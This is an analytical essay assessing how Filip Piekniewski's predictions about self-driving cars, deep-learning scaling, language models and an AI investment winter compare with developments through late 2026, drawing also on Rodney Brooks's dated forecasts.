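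Piekniewski was probably right that Waymo would run "at a massive loss". Karpathy also said that its cars were not yet economical. In January 2026, Brooks put its revenue at about $350 million a year, which is small beside the $5.6 billion it had raised to expand, and nearly half of its miles in California now carry no passenger. Revenue alone is not enough to calculate the loss. But Piekniewski was wrong to infer that an unprofitable deployment "proves nothing" about autonomy, because a service can be too expensive to make a profit even when no human is driving.

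### What disengagements could show

Before good crash data existed, Piekniewski plotted California's disengagement figures each year against human crashes and deaths. He wrote in 2019 that true safety might be "somewhat better or significantly worse" than his charts indicated.

Templeton called disengagements a "messy statistic". Companies count them differently, some drive on harder roads than others, and safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. Software also disengages when a diagnostic check fails, often when there is no danger. He recommended Waymo's method of replaying each event in a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. The outcome can range from no problem to a fatal crash.

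Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,000 miles for 2018, while humans have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, by Templeton's figures. Treating a disengagement as equivalent to a crash would have made Waymo look about 45 times worse than a human driver. Later crash studies found Waymo safer than human drivers, so Piekniewski's caveat was wrong about the direction of the error, at least for Waymo.

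### End-to-end learning, software 2.0 and lidar

Piekniewski also made three technical claims that can be checked against how companies build their cars today.

In May 2018 he doubted that "a single person on Earth" still believed in end-to-end learning for self-driving cars, though he added that he could be wrong. In end-to-end learning, one network turns camera images directly into driving actions. He thought the idea was right in some ways, because people make many driving decisions without putting them into words. But he objected that an image contains far more information than a steering command, so a network can easily learn the wrong connection between them.

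That was a real difficulty, but his forecast was badly wrong. With version 12 of FSD, in early 2024, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with an end-to-end network. Waymo has partly adopted end-to-end learning. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes the company on combining "the efficiency of end-to-end learning" with its own more structured methods, which divide driving into stages that engineers can test separately. It is not clear how Waymo combines the two. Waymo's system, the safest on the road, is therefore a hybrid, which gives Piekniewski some support against pure end-to-end learning.

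Piekniewski was also wrong that trained programs, which Karpathy called "software 2.0", would collapse as expert systems had. Trained programs have kept spreading. Tesla later replaced rules written in C++ with vision networks, as Trencseni (2025) noted in *Karpathy*, though he pointed out that browsers, games and most business software still ran on conventional code.

Piekniewski was most accurate about lidar. In May 2021 he argued that it helps a great deal, because it gives a car the rough shape of its surroundings without guesswork, but that it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. A car cannot work out from lidar alone what other people intend or what a line of cones means, and Waymo's trouble at construction sites is consistent with that. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin show that a car can carry passengers without lidar, though not yet that it can do so as safely as Waymo's cars.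 Piekniewski thought Teslas would be much safer with lidar, and the railway crossing incidents make that plausible.

### How Rodney Brooks did

Brooks was about as skeptical as Piekniewski, but he attached dates to his predictions in January 2018, which makes his mistakes easier to see. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He scored the prediction as "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain miss, because the cars relied on remote staff and were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

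He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. To make the test harder for himself, he agreed to count services with remote operators, but not those with a safety driver in the front. In mid-2026 he declared the prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo would need to grow about fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Brooks's record is not uniformly better than Piekniewski's. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, which already looks doubtful. He was also eight years too pessimistic about San Francisco, but that error can at least be measured. Piekniewski gave no date for Waymo's expansion, only the condition that a breakthrough had to come first, so his error can't be measured the same way.

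## How the forecast of an AI winter turned out

Eight and a half years after Piekniewski's essay, the AI winter he forecast has not come. Investors did retreat from self-driving cars around 2022, but AI as a whole kept growing and became far more capable than he thought deep learning could make it. The best remaining evidence for his forecast is that AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 and companies are borrowing heavily to pay for AI.

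### Why the forecast is hard to refute

In the 2018 essay, which VentureBeat reprinted, Piekniewski wrote that a winter was "almost certain" to come at some point. A few days later, he argued that it would come if AI earned less than investors expected from the amount they had put in, even if it was making a lot of money. He believed autonomous vehicles were the main target of this investment and the application least likely to work, so he expected their failure to start the collapse.

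Someone who knew nothing about neural networks could have predicted that another AI winter would almost certainly come eventually. AI became a field in 1956, and by 2018 it had been through two winters, or about 0.032 a year. If the yearly chance stays constant, the probability of at least one new winter within n years is 1 − (1 − 0.032)^n, which gives 23% for eight years, 80% for fifty and 96% for a century. Piekniewski therefore deserves credit only if the winter comes soon or for the reason he gave.

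Piekniewski treated hype as a lagging indicator, so only the length of the boom can count against his forecast, and he never said how long would be too long. In October 2018 he wrote that the bubble would take "a while" to deflate, and when he admitted the delay in May 2021, he again gave no date.

### Investment since 2018

As defined earlier, an AI winter is a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. According to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, corporate investment in AI rose from about $80 billion in 2018 to about $360 billion in 2021. It then fell to about $250 billion in 2022 and $200 billion in 2023, before recovering to about $250 billion in 2024.

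The drop from 2021 to 2023 was about 44%, the closest Piekniewski has come to being right. But the index includes mergers and acquisitions, so a few big deals can move it a lot, and investors were retreating from technology companies in general as interest rates rose. Interest in AI was growing at the same time. In January 2023, MIT Technology Review (2023) described venture capitalists who were looking for new startups as cryptocurrency faded and saw from generative AI (systems that produce text or images) how the technology might become a product. Fortune (2025) reported that leading venture firms raced to invest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

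Piekniewski had also misjudged funding earlier. In December 2020, Piekniewski (2020) wrote in *AI Update, Late 2020* that funding felt like a "far cry" from its peak a few years before, and he expected public money to replace private money. Private companies then had a record year for funding in 2021.

People have announced the end of the boom several times since. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones, after reporting that its predecessor had cost less than $6 million to train. This cast doubt on the idea that AI companies needed enormous sums. Later that year, the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 set off more talk of an AI winter. IBM's podcast episode *Google Antitrust, Anthropic's USD 183B leap* covered both that talk and Anthropic's new $13 billion funding round.

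### The signs he saw in 2018

Piekniewski thought an AI winter was already visible in the behavior of leading researchers. His most precise evidence was that Andrew Ng, a prominent promoter of deep learning, had gone from 0.802 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.263 in 2018.

This is very weak evidence. The 2018 figure covers less than five months, or about 38 tweets by one man. Ng's rate had also fallen by nearly half before, from 0.605 in 2014 to 0.320 in 2015, and AI boomed afterwards. Piekniewski also noted that Yann LeCun had given up running Facebook's AI research to become its chief AI scientist, and that several researchers were meeting officials in France and Canada. He took this as a hint that companies were losing interest, but they went on to spend far more.

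In June 2018 he made a bolder claim, that each death caused by a self-driving car and each AI startup that quietly folded would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. He was probably exaggerating for effect. Over the next three years he reported on the distressed sales of Drive.ai and Element AI and the apparent liquidation of Voyage. By his rule, those three events alone would have cut the number of willing investors to one-eighth.

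### The self-driving winter of 2022

Piekniewski was much closer to the truth about the self-driving industry. In *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, Oreskovic (2022) cited an analysis of 14 autonomous driving companies that had recently gone public. On average, they had lost 81% of their market value. Velodyne, which made lidar sensors, was down 95%, and Embark, which wrote software for self-driving trucks, was down 97%. Oreskovic suggested watching whether any big carmakers would give up. Eight days later, Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their joint self-driving company.

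Some of this had little to do with self-driving, since many young technology companies that went public in 2020 and 2021 lost most of their value. Share prices also don't measure new investment. Still, Piekniewski was right that investors would be disappointed with autonomous vehicles, as he had said for years.

Investors still had faith in the rest of AI. The newsletter that carried Oreskovic's article also reported that Stability AI, which made an image generator, had just raised $101 million, and that Jasper, a startup less than two years old whose software wrote marketing copy, had raised $125 million. Piekniewski had assumed that investors would judge all of deep learning by self-driving cars, but they evidently treated the cars as one product among several. This was reasonable, because a mistake in a marketing email does not endanger lives as a car's mistake can. Piekniewski should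 have been able to see this, since he made a similar argument about shops without cashiers.

### Why scaling worked

Piekniewski's main technical argument was that deep learning did not scale, meaning that bigger models with more computing power and data would not produce much better results. He based this on an OpenAI chart of the computing power used to train well-known AI systems. The chart began with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012 by recognizing objects in photographs. He pointed out that later networks had stopped improving much at about 100 times AlexNet's computing power, and concluded that a network a thousand times bigger than AlexNet would not be qualitatively better.

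In November 2019 Piekniewski put the argument more strongly, writing that the computing power available to AI had grown about 10,000-fold since 2015 while accuracy on ImageNet "had barely moved". He granted that ImageNet was probably not the best measure, and it was a poor one for three reasons.

First, Piekniewski himself acknowledged that the most recent points on OpenAI's chart were systems that played games, so the extra computing power had not gone into ImageNet models. Comparing the computing power of game-playing systems with the accuracy of ImageNet models doesn't show how accuracy changes with computing power.

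Second, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and mistakes in ImageNet's labels make the practical limit lower. Near that limit, even a much better model can score only slightly higher. For example, a network that improves from 90% to 95% makes half as many errors but gains only five points on a chart.

The third problem was data. Piekniewski recognized that more computing power would not help much without far more examples to learn from. His most important mistake was to think that, in practice, so many examples existed only in simulated games. The internet held an enormous amount of text, and nobody had to label it, because a language model learns by predicting the next word, which the text already contains.

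Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI tested scaling directly in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power, as long as the other two factors weren't limiting performance. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, as 2023 lecture slides from AGH, a university in Kraków, noted.

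For computing power C, the loss was roughly proportional to C^(-0.05):

| Increase in computing power | Loss compared with the start | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100 times | 0.79 | 21% |
| 10,000 times | 0.63 | 37% |

Piekniewski was therefore right that returns diminish, since each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. But he was wrong to infer that scaling would stop being worthwhile, because modest reductions in loss made the models much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training.

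In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of data they used. With the same computing power, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on about four times as much text outperformed one with 280 billion. Piekniewski had been right to stress data, but the result made scaling more efficient, the opposite of what he expected.

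Like Piekniewski, many researchers underrated scaling and were surprised that simply making models bigger worked for so long. The claim in the AGH slides that "nobody expected" this is too strong, because OpenAI was betting on it.

Piekniewski also predicted in 2019 that AI's electricity use would soon end its rapid growth. The energy efficiency of chips was improving more slowly than before, so he expected training large models to stay expensive. Training costs did become enormous, but he underestimated how much companies would be willing to spend.

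### His views on language models

In the same post, Piekniewski called GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, "a yet another gibberish manufacturing machine" and said it understood nothing of what it generated. He also published an article GPT-2 had written in imitation of his style, and asked readers to consider whether future historians would be impressed or baffled by the AI of the 2010s. His harsh verdict on GPT-2 was defensible at the time, since the model often lost track of the topic after a few paragraphs, but he was wrong to treat its weaknesses as permanent.

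Piekniewski's fullest response to the models that followed was *Ai Reflections*, published in April 2023 (Piekniewski, 2023). He reported that GPT failed almost all the unfamiliar programming problems he gave it. He wrote that ChatGPT was "terrible" at mathematics and that GPT-4 was much better, and he was willing to bet that OpenAI had secretly equipped GPT-4 with conventional mathematical software. He also said that 50% of GPT's output was pure invention, but did not explain how he had measured this.

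Language models learn by predicting what comes next in a sequence, as Piekniewski's own Predictive Vision Model did, and he conceded that they showed "just how powerful that paradigm can be". He still thought language was the wrong thing to predict, because it only distantly reflects the physical world. He had backed a training method much like the one that produced the boom, but he expected it to succeed with video.

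His main objection was that a language model is trained only to predict the most probable next word, and that this objective did not concern truth and never would. This reasonably described the first stage of training, but developers have since added stages that reward a model when its answer to a mathematical problem is correct or its program passes a test. He was right about the weakness, since models still make things up, but wrong that developers could never train them for correctness.

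By late 2026, language models were solving problems that had defeated specialists for decades, which a machine that produced only gibberish could not do. In October, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its Claude models had found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explained that OpenAI's AI had also refuted it, with a proof that a computer could check line by line.

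Piekniewski's later posts do not go that far. In an October post, *The Church of AGI*, Piekniewski (2023) wrote that there was "absolutely no question" that AI had made progress, and that many people were using it sensibly as a tool. He compared belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, to a religion. He also warned that a "day of judgement" for technology's elites might be coming soon, which sounds like a restatement of his AI winter forecast.

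In November 2024, Piekniewski ruled out human-like intelligence before the late 2040s because he judged the futurist Ray Kurzweil's timeline to be at least 23 years behind. Kurzweil had expected a $1,000 computer to match an insect's brain by 2001. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) replied that a bee can fly for miles, find a flower and return to the hive, whereas the military drones in Ukraine still needed a remote pilot.

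The argument depends on machines acquiring abilities in the order that animals evolved them. Yet Piekniewski had often cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than tasks people consider intellectual. If the paradox holds, a machine may prove theorems long before one can fly like a bee, so the slow progress of drones is little guide to when machines will prove theorems. As of July 2026, the post containing this argument was still the newest AI post Piekniewski had listed on his blog, and he had not withdrawn the winter forecast there.

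### The market fall of 2026

Piekniewski's reasoning about money has held up better than his reasoning about models. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

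Later that month the Bank of England warned about AI borrowing. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

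Piekniewski made a similar argument in 2018, when he said that expectations mattered more than current income. He also deserves some credit for noticing an early case of circular financing. In November 2019, he passed on rumors that much of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI would return to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing.

A fall in share prices does not by itself meet the test for an AI winter, which is based on how much new money goes into AI over a year. Share prices reflect what investors think existing companies are worth. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a bubble as a period when prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. By that definition, a bubble can burst even if the technology works, as happened with internet companies in 2000. A crash could still cause a winter by making it harder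 for AI companies to raise money.

So far, AI companies can still raise the money they need. Two weeks after the November sell-off, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest IPO on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). That is about as much as Stanford's count of all corporate investment in AI for 2018. The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. One IPO cannot show that the boom will last, and companies often sell shares near the top of a market, but investors do not put this much money into an AI company during an AI winter.

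If investment halves in the next few years, Piekniewski will be right that a winter was coming. He will still be wrong about "sooner", and probably about the cause, since investors in 2026 are worried about debt and data centers rather than self-driving cars. The winter would also be milder than the one he had in mind, because even half of the 2024 total would be well above what companies invested in the year he wrote the essay.

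### Cashiers and drivers

Piekniewski had a sound reason to forecast in 2021 that AI would replace cashiers and not drivers. Cameras had become very cheap, and a shop can refund a customer it charges for the wrong sandwich, but a driving mistake may kill someone.

He has been right about drivers so far. Waymo's growth threatens their jobs in some cities, but people still drive most ride-hailing passengers in the United States.

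He was wrong about cashiers. The United States had about 3.3 million of them in 2021 and more than three million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Amazon, the best-known operator of checkout-free shops, began removing the technology from its larger grocery stores in 2024 and announced in January 2026 that it would close all its Amazon Go shops. Accel Robotics, Piekniewski's employer at the time of the forecast, did not grow into a major chain. The technology is still used in places such as stadiums and airports, where customers will pay to avoid a queue.

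An ordinary supermarket can let customers scan their own shopping, which is cheaper than using cameras. Piekniewski had checked whether mistakes would be tolerable, but gave too little thought to whether cameras would be worth their cost.
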